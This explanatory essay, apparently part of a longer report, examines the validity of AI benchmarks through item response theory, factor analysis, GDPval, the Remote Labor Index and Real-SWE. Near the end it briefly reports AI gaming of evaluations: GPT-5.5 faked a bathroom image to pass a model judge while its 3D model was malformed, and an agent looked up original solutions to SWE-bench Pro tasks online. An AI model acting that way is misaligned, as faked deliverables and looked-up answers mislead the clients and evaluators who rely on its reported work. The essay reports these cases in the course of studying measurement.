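In the deep world, high scores on code and science are good evidence that a model can also do untested tasks such as negotiation, but in the contingent world they are evidence only if its developer has worked on those tasks too. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A factor analysis of existing benchmarks can't settle the question for management or negotiation, because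 those benchmarks hardly cover either.

### When an order isn't enough

A company choosing between two models at the same price needs to know only which is better for its work. If the better one costs twice as much, the company also needs to know how much better it is, and benchmarks are less reliable for that. Recht and colleagues also remade CIFAR-10, a test that uses tiny pictures. The best model still led an older one, but its lead grew from 2.5 points on the original pictures to 5.8 on the new ones.

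Some decisions depend on a model's absolute level of ability. Suppose a developer promises extra security for any model that can complete at least half of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. The developer's test never counts a failed attempt as a success, but it marks 40% of successful attempts as failures because they don't follow the expected route.

| Model | True success rate | Score | Needs extra security? | Decision from the score |
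|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 48% | Yes | No |
| B | 60% | 36% | Yes | No |
| C | 40% | 24% | No | No |

The ranking is perfect, yet the developer releases two dangerous models without the promised protection.

Scores that are too high cause trouble for deployment even when the models are ranked correctly. A company that needed 80% accuracy on photographs would have accepted the top ImageNet model at 82.9%, then got 72.2% on new photographs from the same source. Claims of human-level skill have the same weakness. If people averaged 80% on the original images, the model would appear to beat them, but whether it still did on the new images would depend on how much the harder photographs lowered people's accuracy, which can't be learned from the ranking of the models.

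Combining many benchmarks doesn't give an absolute measure of a model's capability. Epoch AI merges dozens of them into its Capabilities Index and describes a value on the index, by itself, as "an abstract number". Epoch AI gives the number a concrete meaning by converting it into expected scores on particular benchmarks, but any faults in those benchmarks also affect the expected scores.

Even if a benchmark only ranks models correctly, a developer can sometimes use it to estimate their true success rates by measuring a few models directly. In the hacking example, human reviewers who carefully checked Model A's attempts would find that the test misses 40% of its successes, and the developer could lower the threshold from 50% to 30%. This works only if the test misses the same share of each new model's successes. If Model D solves the tasks in more unusual ways and the test misses 60% of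 its successes, a true success rate of 70% becomes a score of 28%, which is below the lowered threshold, and the developer wrongly judges Model D safe.

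## How can a benchmark's validity be tested?

The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* treats validity as the question of how far a score holds beyond the items in the test. Some ways to test validity require only the benchmark and its documentation. Others require results from dozens or thousands of models, and one requires a theory of the ability being measured.

### Checklists

Bean and colleagues turned the findings of their survey into eight recommendations for benchmark makers:

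1. Define the construct.
2. Measure that construct and nothing else.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. Acknowledge the limitations of any older dataset that supplies items.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Compare models with proper statistics.
7. Analyse the models' errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures its construct.

Some of the detailed advice is easy to follow. If researchers disagree about what a word like "reasoning" means, benchmark makers can at least state what doesn't count, such as repeating a memorised answer. If the task requires a strict output format, they can test formatting separately and allow retries, to distinguish formatting mistakes from failures at the task. If the construct has several parts, as it did in 61.2% of the surveyed benchmarks, they should score each part separately.

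BetterBench, a 2024 checklist by Reuel and colleagues, has 46 criteria that cover a benchmark from design to retirement. Many are practical, such as whether other people can rerun the evaluation.

Applying a checklist takes only a careful reader and identifies gaps in the evidence, but it can't establish whether the scores measure what the benchmark's makers claim. A benchmark could meet every criterion and still have a wrong answer key. The result also depends on the reviewer, since Bean and colleagues' reviewers barely agreed on whether a paper had defined its construct.

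### Item response theory

Average accuracy reveals little about why a model succeeds or where it fails, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* complains. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. It estimates the ability of each model and the properties of each item together. For multiple-choice items, the probability of a correct answer is

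P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average model is usually at 0 and most models are between −2 and 2. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the success rate rises as ability passes b. The success rate of a very weak model is c, which is 25% if the model guesses randomly among four options. When θ equals b, P is halfway between c and 1.

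The first two rows of this table apply the formula to an easy item (a = 1, b = −1) and a hard one (a = 2, b = 1), both with four options.

| Item | Weak model (θ = −1) | Average model (θ = 0) | Strong model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 80% | 96% |
| Hard | 26% | 34% | 91% |
| Wrong reference answer | 22% | 13% | under 1% |

The hard item separates the strong model from the average one by 57 points but barely separates the average model from the weak one. The easy item separates each of these pairs by about 17 points.

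The third row needs one more symbol, d, which is the success rate of an extremely strong model. The term (1 − c) then becomes (d − c). For a sound item d is close to 1, but if the reference answer is wrong, d can be 0. Weak models sometimes guess the reference answer, while strong models work out the true answer and are marked wrong. The curve therefore falls as ability rises (in the table, a = 2 and b = 0).

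Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to look for wrong reference answers among 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. They first estimated the abilities of 114 models, mainly from items on which better models did better. They then held those abilities fixed, fitted each item's curve with d = 1 and with d = 0, and flagged the item if the d = 0 curve fitted better.

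The method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong reference answer. One reference answer about business etiquette in Japan included the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Later benchmarks had copied other errors from older ones, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro.

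These percentages are less certain than they look, because GPT-5.4 decided which answers were wrong after considering the judgements of several other strong models. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct reference answer and the judges will confirm the flag. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models rejected the reference answer gives much of the same benefit without any curves, with 91.5% precision among the top 200.

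A model can also look suspicious if it often agrees with wrong reference answers. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2, a model that developers use to score other models' responses during training, agreed with 78% of the wrong answers they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these tests.

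### Must every item agree with the total?

A simpler check needs no estimate of difficulty. Nearly all leaderboards rest on the assumption that the average score sums up what a model can do. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that if this is true, models that pass one item should be more likely to pass any other. An item that correlates negatively with the rest should therefore be re-examined.

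They applied this check to nine benchmarks. Where it worked best, experts found evident flaws in 84% of the items it flagged. Such flaws can greatly change a model's rank when scores are close. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the questions were revised.

But a negative correlation doesn't prove that an item is bad. Suppose a mathematics test is mostly algebra, with a few geometry problems. If the models that are best at algebra happen to be worse at geometry, sound geometry problems will have negative correlations. Removing them automatically would make the test more consistent but narrower. The check can also miss errors, especially on items that nearly every model gets right or wrong. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), which looks for flaws by altering the questions and checking how models' answers change,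 also finds too few of the known errors to replace a full review.

The Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, sets c to 0 and gives every item the same discrimination. It adds little for ranking models. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that if all the models answer the same items, the Rasch model's ability estimates rank them in the same order as their average scores.

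Item response theory is more useful for choosing items. In the Rasch model, an item gives P(1 − P) information about a language model's ability, where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and less than 0.05 when it is 95%, so a tester can skip most of the items that are far too easy or too hard. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports that selecting items this way gave more valid and less variable results on MMLU with fifty times fewer items.

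None of this shows what θ measures. If models could answer every question on a history test correctly by choosing the longest option, the curves might still fit well, but θ would measure the ability to spot the longest option instead of knowledge of history.

### Separating reasoning from safety

Some tests depend on more than one ability. A version of item response theory for two abilities, leaving out guessing, is

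P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Suppose θ₁ is reasoning and θ₂ is safety, and an item in a safety test has a₁ = 1.5, a₂ = 0.1 and b = 0. A model that reasons well but behaves unsafely (θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = −1) passes 80% of the time. A model with the opposite strengths passes 20% of the time, so someone using the safety score to pick the safer model would pick the wrong one.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI institute Ai2, looks for such items. It analyzes the results of 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using any information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, which the researchers named general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlate with each dimension.

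| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful but not harmless requests | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.89 | 0.21 |

The minus signs for safety have no meaning in themselves, because the direction of a dimension in such a model is arbitrary. HarmBench and the other tests of harmful requests all correlate strongly with the safety dimension in the same direction, so the negative end is presumably the safe one. The minus sign in WMDP's −0.89 for reasoning is meaningful, because the benchmark gives credit for not supplying dangerous facts and weaker models can supply fewer of them.

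One item in BBQ, a bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reached the same conclusion by comparing scores across benchmarks. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often than accuracy.

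The method works on parts of a benchmark too. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as a request for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, are much less related to the safety dimension than its requests for phishing emails are.

The number of dimensions found depends on which benchmarks are included. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted similar statistical models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They found three factors within safety: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. These results don't contradict Ai2's, because when six reasoning benchmarks are included, the contrast between reasoning and safety can outweigh finer distinctions.

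Researchers can also specify the dimensions in advance and test whether the data fit. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) does this for HarmBench, with separate factors for standard, contextual and copyright items. This is a stricter use of the method because researchers can't invent a name for each factor after seeing which items belong to it.

BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would pass an unseen question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's average on that benchmark. But Ai2 found that the plain average was slightly better at ranking models on held-out questions, so BenchMIRT's main benefit is in interpreting scores. A developer could also misuse its estimates to remove the most revealing safety questions and produce a test that an unsafe model would pass.

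### Separating ability from size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, builds the effect of model size into factor analysis. Scores still depend on abilities, but each ability now depends on size:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Kearns fitted this "structured capabilities" model to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. Kearns also put the scores through a logistic transformation, which stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 95% to 99% counts for about ten times as much as a rise from 50% to 54%.

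An ordinary factor model, fitted to the untransformed scores, produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. The structured model produced three sizeable factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was associated mostly with simple tasks such as counting objects, the second with tasks such as judging causes and spotting sarcasm, and the third with keeping track of several steps.

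Kearns concludes that size had created the illusion of a dominant factor. But in the thesis's own comparisons, a factor model with transformed scores and *no* information about size also produced three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor.

Adding size improved two standard measures that balance fit against complexity, but it made the absolute fit slightly worse. It raised one measure of the transformed model's error from 0.062 to 0.068.

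In a second experiment, Kearns left out one kind of task at a time, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the top 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components ("observational scaling laws") | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The second method resembles factor analysis but doesn't allow for errors specific to one task. The structured model beat it on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one task, "temporal sequences", accounted for about 70% of the difference. Comparing the two methods task by task would be a more sensitive test, but the difference in the published errors isn't significant by that test either. There is stronger evidence that a language model's performance on other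 tasks predicts its score much better than its size does.

All the tasks are multiple-choice and come from one collection, so the factors could include skill at that format. Kearns also chose the factors' names after seeing the results. The thesis calls the factors valid measures of ability, but this evidence is not enough to support that claim.

### A table of abilities and formats

Researchers need to measure at least two abilities in at least two formats to separate an ability from the format of the test. Campbell and Fiske proposed this design for psychology in 1959 and called the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the invented example below, which uses mathematics and law, each number is the correlation between models' scores on two tests.

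| | Mathematics, multiple choice | Mathematics, free response | Law, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, free response | 0.60 | | |
| Law, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.45 | |
| Law, free response | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The tests correlate more strongly when they share a format than when they share a subject. The two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.75 and the two free-response tests at 0.70, even though their subjects differ. The two mathematics tests correlate at 0.60 and the two law tests at 0.55, which on their own look like decent evidence that each pair measures one ability. Tests that share neither subject nor format correlate at 0.425 on average; sharing a subject adds 0.15 to that, and sharing a format adds 0.30. A high score on the multiple-choice mathematics test is therefore better evidence of skill at multiple-choice tests than of skill at mathematics.

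Measurement noise can also lower these correlations. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their expected correlation is at most √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if they measure the same ability.

Real benchmarks rarely come in such neat sets, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* approximates the design with 53 models and existing benchmarks. In a regression on the correlations between reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, sharing a score format had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a construct. Models' rankings for gender bias and racial bias within one benchmark were also more alike than their rankings for gender bias on two different benchmarks.

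The size of the format effect is uncertain. When *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* divided the tests only by whether a language model graded them, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the construct coefficient fell below zero. Many of the model-graded tests are about refusal, so the format coefficient may include some of the construct's effect. The analysis also doesn't control for general ability, which raises the correlations between capability tests of every kind.

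The method can support a benchmark as well as undermine it. Researchers created over-refusal tests to catch models that refuse harmless requests. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on these tests, as the designers intended.

A weak correlation between two tests of the same construct isn't always a fault. The Apgar score for newborns, for example, combines five signs of health that need not correlate. If "safety" is a similar combination, valid tests of its different parts can disagree. Some constructs may need a different table. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose one for properties such as political leaning, but exclude arithmetic and code, where changing a single character can make a right answer wrong.

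### Does "reasoning" need a theory?

Correlations can show that several tests have something in common, but not that it is reasoning. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* argues that researchers should state how reasoning relates to other abilities before they write a test for it. A theory of these relations, which Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, makes predictions that test scores can contradict.

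The paper's example is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, are at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and a general factor is at the top. Under this theory, a test of sequences alone can't measure reasoning, because reasoning also includes deduction and planning. A researcher would write a separate test for each task, check each test, and then combine them.

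Suppose a new reasoning benchmark correlates at 0.9 with a trivia quiz and 0.3 with logic puzzles. This is evidence against the benchmark only because of the theory that reasoning tasks should be more closely related to each other than to trivia.

A poor fit between benchmark results and a theory of abilities could also be evidence against the theory. Kearns describes a study in which Ilić and Gignac tried to group the results of 591 models by the abilities in a theory of human cognition, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They found a general factor that affected every test, plus one that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The correlations alone can't show whether the benchmarks measured the intended abilities poorly or models' abilities are organised differently from people's.

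The paper accepts that a network for language models may differ from the human one. It recommends starting with the human theory because people who hear that a model can reason will take the word in its ordinary sense. That is a good reason to draw predictions from the theory, but not to assume that they will hold. Researchers need to commit to some of the relations in advance, because if they adjust the network every time a prediction fails, no benchmark can fail the test.

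Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a network precise enough to identify them. The paper replies that researchers can build richer networks for models, because they can run hundreds of tests on one model without fatigue affecting the results. More correlations would help, but researchers still have to propose which ones matter.

### Scores for benchmarks

In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure a benchmark's quality with three numbers. They tested 11 models from four families on 15 benchmarks.

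- Consistency is the average agreement (Kendall's τ) between the benchmark's ranking of models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field.
- Discriminability is (standard deviation ÷ average score) × √(share of model pairs more than two points apart).
- Alignment is exp(−12 × inversion rate). An inversion occurs when a larger model fails an item that a smaller model in the same family passes.

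A weighted sum of the three gives an overall score.

| Benchmark | Consistency | Discriminability | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| ARC | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA (social reasoning) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024 ranks first, although it has only 30 problems and its results agree least with those of neighbouring benchmarks. It does well on these formulas because it is hard. Dividing a spread of 15 points by the average score gives 0.75 for a test with an average of 20% and 0.21 for one with an average of 70%. A test on which small models score close to zero can also produce very few inversions.

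Guessing lowers alignment even when every item is sound. If a large model scores 60% and a small one guesses at random among ten options, the small model will be right and the large one wrong on 4% of items (0.4 × 0.1). Alignment is then 0.62. With four options, alignment would be 0.30. Part of MMLU-Pro's low alignment may therefore come from its format rather than from bad questions.

Consistency with other benchmarks can be a misleading test of validity. A benchmark will produce similar results to others if it shares their flaws, and its results may differ because it measures a part of the field that the others neglect.

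Qian and colleagues also used these measures to cut the benchmarks to 35% of their items. The short versions ranked the models in almost the same order as the full ones (an average τ of 0.93), so they are useful for comparing models with less compute. But the selection favours items on which larger models beat smaller ones, so the short versions are less able to reveal an unexpectedly good small model.

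Demand scales describe items without relying on which models passed them. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues defined 18 scales for what a task requires, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields, and had a language model rate every item on each scale. A tested model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

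A model with an ability of 3.5 in reasoning and 2 in chemistry will probably pass an item that demands level 3 in reasoning and 1 in chemistry, and fail one that demands level 2 in reasoning and 4 in chemistry. With 15 models and 63 tasks, the researchers found that these profiles gave better predictions than models trained directly on the text of the items, especially for new tasks and benchmarks.

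The ratings can also reveal a mislabelled benchmark before anyone runs a model on it. If the items in a "reasoning" test average level 4 for knowledge and level 2 for reasoning, the label is misleading. This check depends on accurate ratings, and the studies of benchmark coverage showed that a model can apply labels too generously. Successful prediction is good evidence that the scales capture something relevant, but a scale can improve predictions even if it measures something other than what its name suggests.

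### Models are not a population of people

Most of these methods treat models the way psychologists treat people in a sample, but there are far fewer models to study. A correlation of 0.7 based on 100 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79. With 11 models, as in *Benchmark²*, the interval is about 0.17 to 0.92. Small samples also limit what researchers can estimate. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* mainly uses pass-or-fail marks, partly because finer grades would require more estimates from the same few models.

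Large collections of models are less informative than they look, because many of the models are adapted from the same originals. The formula for near-copies of a question also applies to near-copies of a model. If 4,395 models were divided into families of 50, with a correlation of 0.5 within each family, they would count as about 172 independent models. Ilić and Gignac cut their collection from 3,862 models to 591 largely for this reason. Land and Bikel removed models until no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

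The models in these collections are also mostly open, and many are small. Ai2's 100 models all date from March 2025 or earlier. An item's estimated difficulty and discrimination may not carry over to newer models, and an item that every model in the sample fails provides almost no information about which of two stronger models is better. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* offers some reassurance, because its main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

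Kearns describes deeper problems with comparing models to people. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, which would make the released models an unrepresentative sample. The population of models also changes quickly, and a model's size affects its scores in a way that has no human equivalent. A question's difficulty for 15-year-olds changes slowly over decades, but it can become much easier for models within a month if it enters their training data. A correlation between two abilities could also disappear when developers change their training priorities.

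Researchers could repeat these analyses on current models if they had the data. Land and Bikel's method needs only a record of which model passed which item, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that the lack of such records is holding back work on validity. When a developer publishes only a total score, outsiders cannot find the items that its best model failed for the wrong reason.

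## Do realistic tasks with expert graders solve the problem?

Some benchmark makers no longer use short questions with stored answers. They collect long tasks from professionals, often keep the tasks private, and pay people to judge the results. This deals fairly well with the problem of the single reference answer, but the resulting tests have few tasks, and outsiders often can't check them.

### GDPval

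OpenAI's GDPval measures how often a model's work is at least as good as an experienced professional's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, in *GDPval*, describe how they built it:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector they chose the highest-earning occupations that were mostly digital, which gave 44 in all. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its work was digital, according to GPT-4o.
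2. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own past work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished product. Reviewers checked each task about five times.
3. For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, or five per occupation, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's product with the human one. They saw no labels, and chose the better product or declared a tie.
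4. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The score is the share of comparisons that the model won or tied.

An industrial engineer who worked on the project describes tasks about redesigning a workplace to shorten walking distances, with measured drawings attached.

The best model in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That was in 2025, and OpenAI's models had been improving steadily on the test, so current models should do considerably better.

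Two experts who graded the same product agreed 71% of the time, with half credit when only one of them declared a tie. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's responses sometimes included its name.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5, which compares the two products using a rubric that experts wrote. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21 points above. The grader also agreed less with experts about the more capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output more highly.

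Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. A second group of experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of them. They called it bad or catastrophic in 29%. In the remaining cases, roughly half of the total, it was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can complete a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, started with the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. They removed categories that involve physical labour, take a long time to evaluate or don't suit their grading software, which left 43.

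They then bought samples of past work from freelancers for an average of $41 each. Each included the brief, the input files and the finished product. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from outside Upwork, they had 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's categories. They published only ten. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. One brief is for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to go with a recorded voiceover.

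Three people compare each model's product with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether the model's product satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at release, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
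| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by mid-2026. Some of the improvement came from a better setup. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised their work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

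Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time in the original tests, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement was likely even by chance because nearly all the work failed. If two evaluators each accepted a random 3% of projects without looking at them, they would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The agreement rate therefore provides little information about how evaluators handle close calls. The low scores are still believable because many of the failures were obvious. For example, 17.6% of the products had corrupted files, and one video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

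### Why are the two results so different?

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. How the researchers ran the model may explain part of the gap, but the tests also differ in more important ways.

The choice of tasks is probably the main difference between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. GDPval draws on office occupations, and many of its tasks produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in 3D design, architecture, video and games, where a model has to use specialised software and check the result by eye or ear. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested did best at image generation, simple audio work, report writing and code for data visualisations. In the weighting formula for narrow coverage, the two benchmarks give very different weights to work that models do well.

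Longer tasks are a less convincing explanation. GPT-5 and other models did succeed less often on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index, where models still cannot do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music.

Differences in how complete the instructions are can't explain much of the gap, because both tests supply nearly everything the worker needs. Experts rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, and the freelance briefs came from the professionals who had completed the projects. Complete instructions do, however, raise scores on both tests compared with ordinary work. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files.

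The two tests also set different standards for success. A GDPval grader only has to pick the better of two unlabelled products, so the model's product can win despite its flaws if the human's is worse. A Remote Labor Index evaluator knows which product is the professional's and treats it as the standard, and one serious fault is enough for a client to reject the model's work.

A stricter grading standard can greatly lower a score even when the answers stay the same. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, graded answers to 615 business-school questions against checklists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% with partial credit but 49.6% when an answer had to meet every criterion. If a model has an independent 88.4% chance of meeting each of six criteria, it will meet all six only 48% of the time, and a freelance project can fail in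 many more than six ways.

So neither percentage is the share of human work a model can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't imply that models can do whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

### What can ten tasks show?

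Realistic tasks are expensive, so there are usually few of them. Suppose a model solves 4 of 10 independent tasks. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 10), or 15.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 70%. This formula is rough for so few tasks, but an exact method gives a similar range, 12% to 74%. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the model would solve most tasks of this kind.

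Running the same ten tasks again helps only a little. If a model's chance of solving task i is pᵢ and it attempts each of n tasks m times, the variance of its average score is

[variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m] / n

More runs shrink the second term, which is the model's inconsistency, but not the first, which comes from the particular tasks drawn. Suppose both terms are 0.12 for a single run.

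| Test | Total runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, one run each | 10 | ±30 points |
| 10 tasks, eight runs each | 80 | ±23 points |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | ±21 points |
| 80 tasks, one run each | 80 | ±11 points |

This is the effective sample size problem again, with repeated runs in place of near-copies of a question.

Real-SWE, described in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), has this design. Its ten programming tasks come from private code that Specific Labs licensed from other businesses. One task is to fix an invoicing system so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. The agent has to work out many of the details from the code and the surrounding tools. Eight models each attempted every task eight times.

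| Model | Successful runs out of 80 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25 | 31.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23 | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 19 | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 16.2% |

If half of the variance comes from the choice of tasks, as in the example above, Fable 5.1's interval runs from about 16% to 61%, which includes the scores of all seven other models. Comparisons between models are more precise than this because all the models attempted the same tasks. But Fable succeeded in four more runs than GPT-6 Astra, and a single task that Fable solved every time and Astra solved half the time would account for that difference.

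The scores suggest that current models often fail at changes to unfamiliar business software, which no one would expect from near-perfect scores on public coding tests. But an outsider can't tell how many of those failures came from unfair tests. Specific Labs may also have a commercial interest in the result, since it licenses private code and promotes tasks built from that code over tasks that experts or models write.

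### The price of expert judgement

GDPval uses nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At more than an hour each, these take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time. The Remote Labor Index takes much less, about 137 hours per model, because its evaluators spend an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation, with a limit of 20. That is very little time to inspect a project that took a professional a day or more, although the researchers also audit every product that passes.

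Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluators to agree less as models' work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Experts can also disagree with their own profession's earlier decisions. In METR's study, maintainers rejected fixes that their projects had once merged.

Replacing the experts with a model brings back the old problems. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opens both products in the relevant programs and decides whether a client would accept the model's work. The researchers adjusted it until it matched the human pass rate for four earlier models, but on newer models it was too lenient. It gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Opus 4.8 a pass rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its actual 3D model was malformed,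 a flaw that a judge would miss without opening the 3D file.

The judge still ranked the models well (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help a developer choose between versions of a model. But anyone who relied on its scores would think models could do two or three times as much work as they can.

### Private tasks and public evidence

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended tasks like GDPval's because experts write them privately and trained reviewers judge the whole solution. Private tasks are less likely to be in a model's training data, and an agent can't look up their original solutions online, the way one agent did for hundreds of SWE-bench Pro tasks.

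Keeping tasks secret, however, prevents outsiders from checking them. FutureHouse could challenge the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public. The Remote Labor Index has 230 unpublished projects, where a vague brief or a mediocre human product could affect the score unnoticed. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for the 220 GDPval tasks it uses for its main scores, which lets outsiders inspect them but also lets developers practise on them.

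Independent auditors could check a random sample of private tasks without publishing them. If they found no faults in 60 tasks, the true fault rate would probably be below 5%. But they would need enough time and expertise to find the faults, since FrontierMath's first checks greatly underestimated its error rate.

### Why measurement is getting harder

METR faces the same problems with much longer tasks. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the best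 models' time horizon had doubled every four months on the original tasks, and progress on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential.

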